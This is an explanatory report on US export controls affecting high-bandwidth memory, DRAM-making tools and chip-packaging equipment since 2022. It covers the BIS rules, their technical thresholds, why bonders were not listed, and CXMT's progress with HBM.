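# Export controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-packaging equipment since 2022

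## What are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and how do export controls work?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in almost every leading AI chip. It is a stack of dies, or single pieces of silicon with circuits on them, that contain DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Through-silicon vias (TSVs), metal-filled holes in the dies, carry signals up and down the stack. Advanced packaging means joining several dies in one package with very dense connections. Manufacturers use it twice for HBM, first to build the stack and then to join the stack to a processor.

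Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and many machines that make them. Its country-wide rules did not cover HBM until December 2024. That month, the government restricted advanced HBM and some of the equipment for producing it, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

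### Why memory bandwidth limits AI chips

Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can pass to a processor each second. HBM gets most of its bandwidth from having many connections, each running at a fairly ordinary speed. *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025), a presentation for the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, gives figures for comparing HBM with standard memory. A chip of DDR5, the standard memory in servers and PCs, has 4 data connections that each carry up to 6.4 gigabits per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so the chip delivers up to 4 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 3.2 gigabytes per second (GB/s). A stack of HBM3E, the generation in most current AI chips, has 1,024 connections at 8 gigabits per second or more, which comes to at least 1,024 GB/s. This comparison slightly overstates HBM's advantage because it sets one DDR5 chip against a stack of eight or twelve chips. HBM4,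 the next generation, has 2,048 connections and reaches about 2,000 GB/s per stack, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026).

Language models need this because they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the processor has to read all of the model's weights from memory, plus the KV cache, which is a stored record of the conversation so far (Patel, Xie and Bennett, *Scaling the Memory Wall*, 2025).

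Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of about 3,000 GB/s. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB of that memory, and the chip has to read all of it to generate each token. This takes 70 ÷ 3,000 seconds, or about 23 milliseconds, so a single conversation cannot run faster than about 43 tokens per second, however fast the processor is. The calculation for each token needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations. The H100 can in principle do about 2,000 trillion such operations per second, so the calculation takes less than a tenth of a millisecond and the processor is idle for the rest of the 23 milliseconds.

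Operators reduce the problem by processing many conversations together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. But the chip must also read a separate, growing cache for each conversation, and Patel and his co-authors judge that bandwidth still limits most of this work. Buyers therefore pay a lot for bandwidth. CSIS cites an estimate by Dylan Patel that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

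### From wafer to accelerator

Chipmakers divide their work into a front end and a back end. SK hynix, the South Korean company that leads the HBM market, describes the front end as forming circuits on a wafer and the back end as packaging and testing. An HBM die begins in the front end as more or less ordinary DRAM. Conventional DRAM takes about 700 process steps and HBM around 19 more, according to *HBM*, a page by the American toolmaker Applied Materials.

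Those extra steps begin with the vias. An etcher cuts holes about 5 micrometres across partway into the silicon. Deposition tools line each hole with an insulator and a thin layer of metal, a plating tool fills it with copper, and a polisher flattens the surface. The manufacturer then adds wiring and tiny solder-capped bumps on the front of the wafer.

At this point the vias end inside a wafer about 775 micrometres thick. The manufacturer has to remove most of the silicon from the back to reach them, which leaves the wafer too thin to support itself. A temporary bonder therefore first glues the wafer face down to a carrier wafer. A grinder then thins it, an etch exposes the ends of the vias, and plating adds contacts on the back. Then a debonder releases the carrier, and a saw or laser cuts the wafer into separate dies. The dies in today's stacks are about one twenty-fifth as thick as conventional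 DRAM, according to *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026), and they warp easily.

Manufacturers then stack eight, twelve or sixteen DRAM dies on a base die, which handles traffic with the processor. Samsung and Micron put a non-conductive film between the dies and join them one layer at a time with a thermocompression bonder, a machine that bonds dies through their solder bumps using heat and pressure. SK hynix developed a different method, mass reflow with moulded underfill, in which an oven melts all the bumps in the stack at once and resin then fills the gaps. This method is faster and carries heat away better.

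All three large makers of high-bandwidth memory need thermocompression bonders, including SK hynix. Patel and colleagues write that SK hynix sidestepped thermocompression bonding, but they also report that Hanmi, a South Korean toolmaker, supplied all of the company's thermocompression bonders until autumn 2024. According to Hsu's slides, SK hynix moved to an "advanced" version of its method for 12-high stacks, in which a bonder first fixes each die in place with gentler heat and pressure, and an oven then melts the solder throughout the stack.

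Bonding also needs to be very accurate, because a stack works only if every bond succeeds. If each bond succeeds with probability *x*, a stack with *n* bonds succeeds with probability *x*ⁿ. At 99% per bond, 92% of stacks with eight bonds succeed, compared with 89% for twelve bonds and 85% for sixteen. Real stacks probably do worse, since small misalignments add up from layer to layer.

A hybrid bonder is the likely successor. It joins copper pads and the insulator around them directly, without solder bumps, which saves height and leaves room for more dies. SK hynix presented hybrid bonding at the Hot Chips conference as the path to stacks of 20 or more dies, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The industry has expected the technique in the "next generation" of HBM for some time, and Hsu's roadmap shows all three makers waiting until HBM5 to use it.

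After bonding, a moulding press encases the stack in resin, and a tester checks it. Testing matters more for these stacks than for most memory, because one bad stack can spoil a package that also holds an expensive processor.

The last stage puts the stack and the processor side by side. The usual method is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps. TSMC first makes an interposer, a slice of silicon with vias and several layers of fine wiring but no transistors. A flip-chip bonder places the processor and the HBM stacks on it, an oven melts the solder, and resin fills the gaps and covers the dies. The manufacturer then grinds the interposer down to about 100 micrometres to expose its vias, adds larger solder bumps, dices the wafer and completes each accelerator by mounting the piece on a substrate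 that connects to the circuit board.

Much of this "packaging" looks like front-end work. Making an interposer takes lithography, etching and deposition, which is why packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor have to buy interposers from a chip foundry. Even specialists classify some steps differently. Hsu counts carrier bonding and grinding as back end, while Patel, Xie and Bennett discuss the same machines under the front end. Anyone who writes a rule for "front-end equipment" or "packaging equipment" first has to decide which machines belong in each category.

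### The machines and who sells them

The table follows the order of the process. Most of the supplier names for bonding, thinning and moulding come from *Advanced packaging is the engine driving back‑end equipment growth*, an article by the French market-research firm Yole Group.

| Step | Tool | Main suppliers and home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the vias | Deep silicon etcher | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); AMEC, Naura (China) |
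| Lining and filling the vias, forming bumps | Deposition and plating tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Naura (China) |
| Flattening surfaces | Polisher | Applied Materials (US); Ebara (Japan) |
| Attaching and removing the carrier | Temporary bonder and debonder | EV Group (Austria); SUSS MicroTec (Germany); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Thinning and dicing | Grinder, saw or laser | DISCO, Accretech (Japan) |
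| Stacking with solder bumps | Thermocompression bonder | Hanmi, Hanwha Semitech (South Korea); ASMPT (Singapore); Shinkawa, Toray Engineering (Japan) |
| Stacking without bumps | Hybrid bonder | Besi (Netherlands); ASMPT (Singapore); SET (France); Shibaura (Japan) |
| Encasing the stack | Moulding press | TOWA (Japan) |
| Inspection and measurement | Optical and other metrology tools | KLA, Onto (US); Camtek, Nova (Israel) |
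| Testing | Memory tester | Advantest (Japan); Teradyne (US) |
| Placing dies on the interposer | Flip-chip bonder | Besi (Netherlands); ASMPT (Singapore) |

American firms are strong in equipment for the packaging steps that resemble front-end chipmaking. The leading makers of grinding, bonding and moulding machines are Japanese, South Korean, Dutch and Singaporean, so a US rule that bound only US companies would not cover most of those machines.

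The markets for bonders are small. Yole Group estimates 2025 sales at about $542 million for thermocompression bonders and about $152 million for hybrid bonders, out of $6.9 billion for all back-end equipment. But trouble in a small equipment market can disrupt a much larger one. In April 2025 Hanmi, angry that SK hynix had ordered bonders from its rival Hanwha, withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's plants. Patel, Xie and Bennett estimate that without the engineers, SK hynix would within months, if not weeks, have been unable to ship its main products. SK hynix placed a new order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

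### Why China depended on imported HBM

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts their combined share at 97% of wafer production. Chinese AI chip designers also bought from these firms. Huawei, the most important of those designers, relied mainly on Samsung.

China had a large DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), but it came late to HBM. In early 2026, AI Frontiers described its HBM as comparable to what South Korean companies first made in 2016. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, traces the lag partly to CXMT's DRAM, which he put three generations behind the leaders. He also expected trouble with the base die, because the best HBM4 base dies need an advanced logic process that Chinese foundries struggle to run. He was less worried about the vias, since the Chinese firms AMEC and Naura already sell suitable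 etchers, and he thought bonding would slow CXMT down without stopping it.

In October 2026, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cited unnamed sources who said that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E with only 20% to 30% of its chips usable, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. However, Huawei now sells a card with HBM of its own design and does not say who makes the memory.

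### The parts of an export control

An export control usually requires a seller to get a licence before shipping a certain item, and is seldom an outright ban. The government decides how freely to grant licences. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles this licensing and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The parts are easiest to see in a single sale. Imagine that a South Korean company agrees to sell a thermocompression bonder to a memory plant in China. (This is close to life. In May 2025 TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) passed on an unconfirmed Chinese report that Hanmi had told customers there it would stop such shipments.)

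The seller first checks whether its bonder is on a control list. South Korea and the United States each have one. Each entry on the US list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and a technical description, and some also have a performance threshold. The threshold for HBM, in entry 3A090.c, is based on bandwidth per square millimetre.

Whether a listed item needs an export licence depends on its destination. Under a country-wide control, a licence is required for every buyer in that country. Controls can also apply to a company's operations abroad. The HBM rule extends to firms headquartered in the restricted countries, so Huawei, in an example from CSIS, may not buy advanced HBM in China or through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

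If the bonder needs a licence, the outcome depends on the licence policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant can show an exceptional reason, so the requirement works almost as a ban. The US applies this policy to advanced HBM bound for China. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the buyer, the use and the risk that the item ends up elsewhere. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse, and the main effect is that the government knows about the sale.

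There are two common reasons a South Korean company might need an American licence. First, US law covers its bonder if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the machine's value, usually 25%. Second, the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. Under the December 2024 version, the rule can cover a chipmaking machine that contains even one chip made with US equipment. CSIS observes that this could conceivably include every such machine on Earth.

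In practice the rule applies only to types of tool that BIS has specified, and BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. So for a tool of a specified type, our seller would need a US licence, while a Dutch competitor shipping from the Netherlands would not. But the rule may not cover bonders. Zakaria wrote in November 2025 that export controls did not restrict the bonding equipment used for HBM.

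Whether an export needs a licence can depend on the buyer. The Entity List names organisations to which specified exports need a licence, even when the same item could go to other buyers without one. For some organisations, marked "footnote 5" on the list, the foreign direct product rule covers a longer list of foreign-made tools. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* counted sixteen footnote 5 organisations after the December 2024 update, including XMC, a Wuhan company that was developing HBM.

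An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the machine. Since October 2022, US companies have needed a licence for almost anything they knowingly supply to a Chinese plant that makes chips beyond certain technical thresholds, even if the item is not on any control list. An American seller of bonders would have to ask what the plant produces. The South Korean seller would have to do so only if its bonder already fell under US jurisdiction. The control also depends on what the seller knows, and industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers had used shell companies to deceive American exporters about where equipment was going.

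Finally, suppose the bonder is unlisted, the plant is not on the Entity List and no US rule applies. The South Korean government could still use a catch-all control, which lets a government require a licence for an unlisted item because of its use or user. Most export-control systems have one, but governments wrote them mainly with weapons programmes in mind. Officials would have to learn of the sale before they could stop it, and then argue that a machine for stacking memory belongs in the same category as equipment for those programmes.

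## Why did the 2022 and 2023 US rules omit packaging tools?

Before the United States restricted HBM, it listed chipmaking machines that needed a licence for export to China, first in October 2022 and then in a longer list in October 2023. Neither list included bonders, grinders, dicing saws or moulding presses. BIS judged a chip mainly by how small its features were, and packaging does not make them smaller. BIS applied the same reasoning when companies asked whether its end-use rules covered packaging. It did not explain why it left packaging tools off the lists, so the reasons have to be inferred from how it chose the other machines.

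### The machines on the two lists

The first list was a single new entry, 3B090, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule of 7 October. All eleven paragraphs of that entry, which BIS went through one by one in its second equipment rule (2023), covered machines that deposit thin layers, mostly of metals such as cobalt and tungsten, on a wafer. Chipmakers use these metals for the contacts and the lowest layers of wiring, which carry current to the transistors. This wiring has to shrink along with the transistors, and BIS considered it a bottleneck in the newest logic chips.

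The second rule removed 3B090. BIS moved ten of the eleven paragraphs into 3B001, the existing entry for chipmaking equipment, and added many other machines. It also expanded 3B002, the entry for test and inspection equipment. The table lists the machines under the new China controls beside the closest steps in making and packaging HBM.

| Entry | Machines under the 2023 China controls | Closest HBM or packaging step |
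|---|---|---|
| 3B001.a.4 | Tools that grow silicon and silicon-germanium crystal layers | None |
| 3B001.c | Etchers for very fine or highly selective work | Cutting the vias: mostly not covered |
| 3B001.d | Sixteen kinds of deposition tool | Lining and filling the vias: mostly not covered, since the paragraphs concern other metals or much finer structures |
| 3B001.f.1.b | Lithography scanners that print features of 45 nanometres or less | Interposer wiring: not covered, since it is far coarser |
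| 3B001.k to n | Tools and materials for extreme ultraviolet lithography | None |
| 3B001.o | Vacuum annealers that reflow copper, cobalt or tungsten | Melting solder bumps: not covered |
| 3B001.p | Wafer-cleaning tools | Polishing: not covered, as BIS stated in the rule |
| 3B002.b and c | Testers for microwave chips; inspection tools for extreme ultraviolet masks | Testing memory stacks: not covered |

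Of the listed tools, the etchers are the most similar to those used to make HBM. One paragraph covers machines that cut into insulating material, making holes less than 100 nanometres across and more than thirty times as deep as they are wide. A via in an HBM die is about 5 micrometres across, fifty times too wide, and runs through silicon. But another paragraph has no limit on hole size. It covers any directional dry etcher with pulsed power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least twenty separately controlled temperature elements. A via etcher with all three features would have needed a licence for China, so the list may have covered a few of them unintentionally.

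The microwave testers in 3B002 are the only clearly back-end machines on either list, and they are unrelated to memory. Some other back-end test equipment was listed under 3B992, in a less restrictive part of the US list. BIS confirmed in 2023 that items in 3B992 generally needed no licence for China.

### The back-end exclusion

BIS could have controlled packaging tools without listing any. The end-use control in the October 2022 rule applied to any item under US jurisdiction bound for a Chinese "semiconductor fabrication facility" that made sufficiently advanced chips. A parallel rule required "US persons" (American companies, citizens and residents) to get a licence to deliver or service even a wholly foreign machine at such a plant.

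BIS had not defined a fabrication facility, and a company might reasonably have wondered whether the term included OSATs, which assemble, package and test chips for others. The back-end exclusion originated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), published on 28 October 2022, three weeks after the rule. The FAQs defined a fabrication facility as a building where production at the restricted technology level took place. They added that later steps such as assembly, testing and packaging "that do not alter the technology levels are not covered". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), an update from 25 January, repeated the answer.

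At this stage, whether packaging was excluded depended on the building it was in. BIS explained in the same document that it treated each building as a separate facility, and that one restricted production line made the whole building restricted. A stand-alone packaging plant was exempt, but a packaging line in the same building as an advanced chip line might not be. This mattered for memory because a company that makes DRAM may well stack it too.

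A maker of test equipment objected that it might need a licence because of where a customer had put its testers, even though they check chips after production and don't affect the features that make a chip advanced. BIS agreed, and in the October 2023 rule it based the exclusion on the manufacturing step instead of the building. From 17 November 2023, "production" in the end-use control no longer included back-end steps that "do not alter the integrated circuit technology level". BIS added the same exclusion to the rule on US persons. An American engineer could then install a bonder on the packaging line of an advanced Chinese memory plant without a licence under that rule, as long as the bonding did not alter the chips' technology level.

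BIS applied the same principle to a third control, which covered helping Chinese companies build their own chipmaking machines. After October 2023, this control applied only to "front-end" equipment. It restricted the supply of listed American components to a Chinese company developing an etcher, but not to one developing a machine used only in packaging.

BIS did all this deliberately. Another commenter had argued that test machines only "use" chips and have no part in producing them, which would have put testers outside the control. BIS rejected this argument because the EAR's definition of "production" expressly includes testing. The definition also includes assembly, so without the exclusion, the 2022 end-use control would have applied to at least some packaging work.

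BIS did not define "technology level", which left it unclear how the term applied to HBM. It defined only "technology node", which for DRAM depends on the spacing of features on the die. If the two terms mean the same thing, stacking twelve dies does not change the technology level, because the features on each die stay the same, even though stacking is what makes the memory able to supply an AI chip.

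The other problem is that the boundary between front end and back end is unclear. BIS described the front end as running from a blank wafer to a completed one, with the finished circuits still on it. But HBM makers cut vias, thin the silicon and plate contacts on the back while the dies are still part of a wafer. Much of what the industry calls packaging could therefore count as front-end work under that definition. BIS told companies unsure about a particular step to ask it for an advisory opinion.

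### Why BIS left packaging tools off the lists

The best-documented explanation is that BIS was concerned with advanced nodes, the processes that make the smallest features. In the 2022 rule, BIS wrote that chips with smaller dimensions were a security concern because they are faster, store more data and compute more efficiently. The rule repeatedly refers to chips as "packaged or unpackaged", so BIS was treating packaging as a state a chip might be in, not as a source of its performance. Thermocompression bonders do not fit BIS's description of the equipment it added a year later, which it said was used, with limited exceptions, only for logic chips with three-dimensional transistors or at nodes of 16/14 nanometres and below.

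BIS also described its approach as a focus on "key, force-multiplying technologies", but this does less to explain the omission. HBM allows a processor to do far more useful work, so the machines that stack it could easily have counted as force-multiplying.

A related explanation is that packaging tools are also used to make ordinary chips. BIS took this concern seriously for other machines. It dropped a paragraph of 3B090 on tools that deposit very thin layers of cobalt on metal wiring after a commenter pointed out that chipmakers had used the same tools for more than a decade, at nodes as old as 65 nanometres. It narrowed another paragraph, on tungsten tools, after hearing that those tools had been in use for over twenty years. In many paragraphs it replaced "capable of" with "designed for", so that a machine would not need a licence merely because someone could push it to do advanced work.

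Grinders, saws and moulding presses would have failed this test, since factories use them for nearly every kind of chip. The argument is weaker for the two kinds of bonder that matter most for HBM. Yole Group estimates that thermocompression and hybrid bonders together made up about a tenth of back-end equipment sales in 2025, so BIS could have listed them without restricting most of the market. BIS also did not always exempt tools with ordinary uses. Its control on Chinese toolmaking covers front-end machines that work at any node, because a Chinese supply of them would weaken the other controls.

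Foreign supply was another obstacle to controlling packaging tools. Most leading makers are outside the United States, and commenters repeatedly complained that US controls would only shift sales to foreign rivals. BIS had accepted that argument before. In 2015 it removed a control on some etchers because they were available from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export control lists. It restored a narrower version in 2023, noting that only members of the group made etchers of that precision. The 2023 rule also set a presumption of approval for licences where the buyer could get an equivalent foreign machine outside US jurisdiction. If BIS had listed bonders under that policy, it might have approved many of the applications.

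But foreign supply alone cannot explain why BIS left out bonders, because it was willing to act against foreign suppliers when it thought a machine important enough. The advanced lithography scanners on the 2023 list come from Dutch and Japanese companies. For some of these scanners, BIS set the threshold for US jurisdiction at zero, so any controlled American content would bring a scanner bound for an advanced Chinese logic plant under US rules, unless the exporting country had its own control, as Japan had since that July. BIS did nothing similar for bonders.

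The remaining possibility is that officials had not yet recognised HBM as a constraint on AI. This is an inference, but it fits the documents. The 2023 rule refers to memory for "high volume and high-performance data storage" in weapons systems, and to advanced memory that supports data analysis and autonomy on the battlefield. BIS discusses DRAM and NAND, the memory used for long-term storage, when explaining its equipment controls, but does not mention HBM. It was focused on memory's capacity and feature size, while AI chips were limited by how quickly memory could deliver data.

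Omitting packaging tools was understandable in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when few people outside the industry had reason to think about memory stacks. It is harder to excuse a year later, because Patel, Xie and Wong had by then published their account of HBM and CoWoS as parts of the AI supply chain. But BIS had built its rules around process nodes and spent that year refining them.

Public comments did little to push BIS toward controlling packaging tools. BIS received 43 relevant responses to the October 2022 rule as a whole, which covered chips and supercomputers as well as equipment. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), the main American trade group, filed comments on 13 January 2023. BIS sorted the points about equipment into 63 topics. In its summary, the commenters who mention back-end equipment want it exempted, and no one asks BIS to add a bonder. This is unsurprising,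 since most of the participants sell or buy the machines. BIS did accept one commenter's request to go further, extending a paragraph on cobalt plating to a method that works without an electric current.

The focus on advanced nodes seems the strongest of these explanations. It accounts for both the lists and the exclusion, and BIS stated it openly. Wide use and foreign supply made packaging tools unattractive to control, but BIS controlled other machines despite both objections. It would probably have tried to control bonders too if it had considered stacked memory strategic.

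### The change of view in 2024

The 2023 rule remained open for comment until 18 December that year. By then, a Chinese company could not freely buy a leading AI accelerator, but it could still buy the memory for an accelerator of its own design, as Huawei was doing with stacks from Samsung. Those purchases would have become more valuable as China got better at making processors.

The shift became public in the summer of 2024. Bloomberg reported at the end of July that the US government was considering a rule to stop Samsung, SK hynix and Micron from supplying HBM to Chinese companies. In September, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, told a conference in Washington that South Korea's HBM should go to the United States and its allies. Officials must have begun planning before then, but neither event shows exactly when they changed their minds.

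When BIS restricted HBM that December, it set a threshold for bandwidth per square millimetre, which does not depend on the size of a die's features.

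## How do controls on DRAM makers limit high-bandwidth memory?

The December 2024 rule restricted sales of finished HBM stacks to China, but a Chinese company can also try to make its own. Each eight-layer stack requires eight working DRAM dies, so a shortage of dies limits how many stacks the company can make.

Suppose a wafer holds 500 HBM dies and 80% of them work. The 400 good dies are enough for 50 stacks of eight. If 70% of those stacks pass their final tests, the manufacturer gets 35 from the wafer. If only 25% pass, it gets about 12 and needs almost three times as many wafers to sell the same number.

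Governments can limit HBM by making it harder to buy the machines that produce DRAM wafers, even without restricting bonders. But HBM gets its bandwidth from having many connections, so it doesn't need the newest DRAM. *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* (Tom's Hardware, August 2024) noted that the leading makers often used established processes for HBM2E and HBM3. A control that covered only the newest DRAM would therefore miss dies that are good enough to stack.

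The US end-use control applies to Chinese plants that make "advanced-node integrated circuits", so the definition of that term largely determines which DRAM plants American companies can equip. BIS has written three versions of the definition for DRAM.

### Three definitions of advanced DRAM

| Version | DRAM counts as advanced if it has | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less | Denser cell layouts and stacked dies |
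| December 2024 | A cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre | Real 18-nanometre dies, whose cells are larger than the theoretical figure |
| January 2025 | A cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 TSVs per die | Dies with large cells, low density and 3,000 vias or fewer |

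Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a repeating pattern on the die. It is a reasonable guide to how much memory fits into a given area as long as manufacturers arrange their memory cells in the same way. In the usual layout, a cell, which stores one bit, has an area of about six times the square of the half-pitch. At 18 nanometres, that is 6 × 18 × 18 = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.00194 square micrometres.

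A more compact layout needs only four squares per cell. With a half-pitch of 20 nanometres, each cell would take up 4 × 20 × 20 = 1,600 square nanometres. These cells would be smaller than the 18-nanometre cells BIS wanted to control, but the 2022 definition would not cover them. CXMT's president has said the company's first product with this layout will arrive by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

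The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this as one reason for dropping half-pitch from its definition in the December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The other was stacking, which also increases density without shrinking any lines. BIS wrote that the old definition did not capture HBM.

The new density test could. For a stack, BIS divides the total capacity by the area the stack covers. A 24-gigabyte stack of HBM3E holds 192 gigabits. If it covers about 110 square millimetres, its density is roughly 1.7 gigabits per square millimetre, six times the December threshold. (BIS confused matters by writing in one passage of its explanation that it measured density in gigabytes, which are eight times as large. On that reading the same stack would have fallen short. The January text has gigabits.)

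But BIS had set both thresholds wrongly. It took them from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, which gives a cell area of 0.00194 square micrometres and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre for 18-nanometre DRAM. These figures describe a theoretical model, and the cells that factories make at 18 nanometres are larger, so some plants that BIS meant to restrict were outside the definition. BIS had said that it did not intend to change the current effect of its controls on buyers, only to prevent future workarounds.

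The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected the mistake in its December 2024 DRAM definition six weeks later, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The new cell-area threshold is about a third larger, and BIS said the change covered DRAM plants that the December definition had missed. Companies had to comply by 31 January 2025, one month after the compliance date for the December version, so the narrower definition applied for only about a month.

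The January rule also introduced the via count, the only part of the definition specific to stacked memory. It is useful because a company can make dies in one plant and stack them in another. Each die in the HBM3E stack above holds 24 gigabits in 110 square millimetres, so its density when measured alone is about 0.22 gigabits per square millimetre. That is below the December threshold and barely above the January one, and a slightly larger die with the same capacity would fall below both. The via count can identify a plant that makes dies for HBM even if their cells are large and their density is low.

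The threshold of 3,000 vias may be too high. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, a second-hand Turkish account of CXMT's problems, puts the number of vias in an HBM chip at about 3,000. If that is right, a designer could get below the threshold by removing a few vias. This would help only a company whose dies also did not meet the other two tests, and the finished stack would probably still be dense enough to be controlled.

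The density test might also affect packaging plants, because a company could buy ordinary DRAM dies and stack them into an "advanced" chip without shrinking any feature. Under the newer definitions, stacking arguably alters a chip's technology level and so falls outside the back-end exclusion, although BIS might not read its rules that way.

### Tools for the DRAM capacitor

The December rule also listed machines for making DRAM capacitors, a particularly difficult part of the manufacturing process. Each memory cell stores its bit as electric charge in a capacitor, which is two conductors with an insulator between them. As cells get smaller, the capacitor has less room but must still hold enough charge for the chip to read, so manufacturers make capacitors tall and narrow and use better insulators.

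To build a DRAM capacitor, an etcher first cuts a deep hole in a layer of insulating material. A deposition tool later coats the structure with the capacitor's own insulator. Three export-control entries cover these machines, and each has a threshold for the aspect ratio, a feature's depth divided by its width.

| Entry | Tool | Aspect ratio | Other main threshold | Country-wide control for China? |
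|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B993.c.2 | Etcher for insulating material | Above 30:1 | Openings under 40 nanometres | No |
| 3B993.d.4 | Deposition tool for capacitor insulator | Above 50:1 | Dielectric constant above 35 | No |
| 3B001.d.19 | Deposition tool for capacitor insulator | Above 200:1 | Dielectric constant above 40 | Yes |

A hole 40 nanometres wide with an aspect ratio of 30:1 is 1.2 micrometres deep. The dielectric constant measures how much an insulator increases the charge that a capacitor can hold. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator in chips, has a constant of about 4, so these entries concern materials with constants roughly ten times as high. Both deposition entries cover only tools that use two metal-containing chemicals and inject them as liquids, which produces enough vapour to coat the very large surface inside deep holes.

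Only the last of these machines needs a licence for every buyer in China. BIS associates aspect ratios above 200:1 with 3D DRAM, a design that stacks the memory cells inside a single die and that no company was selling in volume when the rule came out. The tools for present-day DRAM are in 3B993, a new entry for equipment that helps to make advanced chips but also has legitimate uses in older production. BIS decided that such equipment did not justify a nationwide licence requirement or a presumption of denial. The same rule moved six older groups of tools out of the country-wide list and into 3B993, including some for high-aspect-ratio etching. (Etchers for through-silicon vias went the other way, onto the country-wide list.)

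For most DRAM tools, the licence requirement depends more on the buyer's plant than on the machine. An American company that knowingly sends an etcher to a plant making advanced DRAM needs a licence under the end-use control, even if the etcher doesn't meet the thresholds in 3B993.c.2.

The entry matters more for machines made outside the United States. The footnote 5 version of the foreign direct product rule had covered only named organisations. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to any plant in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM, but not to plants that make NAND. A South Korean company that knows a Chinese plant makes advanced DRAM will usually need a US licence to ship a capacitor etcher there, unless South Korea has an equivalent control. A Japanese company generally will not, because of Japan's exemption.

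### Why is CXMT not on the Entity List?

BIS did not add CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker and the obvious target of these changes, to the Entity List in December 2024, and it does not seem to have done so since. In January 2025 the US Defense Department put CXMT on a separate list of Chinese military companies, but that list does not require anyone to get an export licence.

BIS gave no public reason for leaving CXMT off the Entity List, so any explanation is partly a guess. The government may have preferred to supervise CXMT's purchases rather than end them. In 2024, Applied Materials and Lam Research had licences to supply the company, according to Tom's Hardware, which also reported orders from Japanese suppliers. A listing would have made those sales harder and angered some of the largest toolmakers in the United States and Japan.

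The January 2025 rule also made a listing less necessary. It restricted plants like CXMT's based on what they produce, and the foreign direct product rule now applied to them. A listing would still be stricter in some ways, because it would cover the company's purchases for older products and for its offices, and exporters could not excuse themselves by claiming not to know what a particular building made.

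CXMT's chips almost certainly meet the current definition, because BIS chose its 2025 thresholds to match real 18-nanometre DRAM and CXMT's is much more advanced. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, measured a smallest half-pitch of 14.8 nanometres in CXMT's fourth-generation DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware. CXMT claims 11.95 nanometres for the fifth generation. Both figures are for the tightest pattern on the die, so they can't be converted directly into a cell area.

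CXMT reached these dimensions without extreme ultraviolet lithography, by printing the finest patterns in several passes. It runs three plants that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, and the plants it is building or planning could take the total past 600,000. By the second quarter of 2026 it had about a tenth of the world's DRAM revenue. CXMT might have grown faster with unrestricted access to foreign tools, but the controls did not keep it small or hold it at 18 nanometres.

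### CXMT's progress with HBM

CXMT has had much more trouble with HBM than with ordinary DRAM. The August 2024 Tom's Hardware article relayed a report that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM2 two years early. That report was probably premature or referred to very small quantities, since Chinese companies still could not make HBM in volume in late 2026.

CXMT's HBM3 has also been late. The company wanted to begin mass production in the first half of 2026, but ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that April that it was still being tested. CXMT was ordering only enough parts and materials for samples, and an industry source doubted that mass production would start that year. The design uses CXMT's fourth-generation DRAM dies, stacked by mass reflow with moulded underfill, the method SK hynix uses.

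By September, DonanımHaber was reporting a yield of 25% to 30% for eight-layer HBM3 stacks. Some stacks that passed failed later quality checks, leaving about 80 of every 100 unusable. The article attributed the losses to the vias and the difficulty of aligning and joining the dies.

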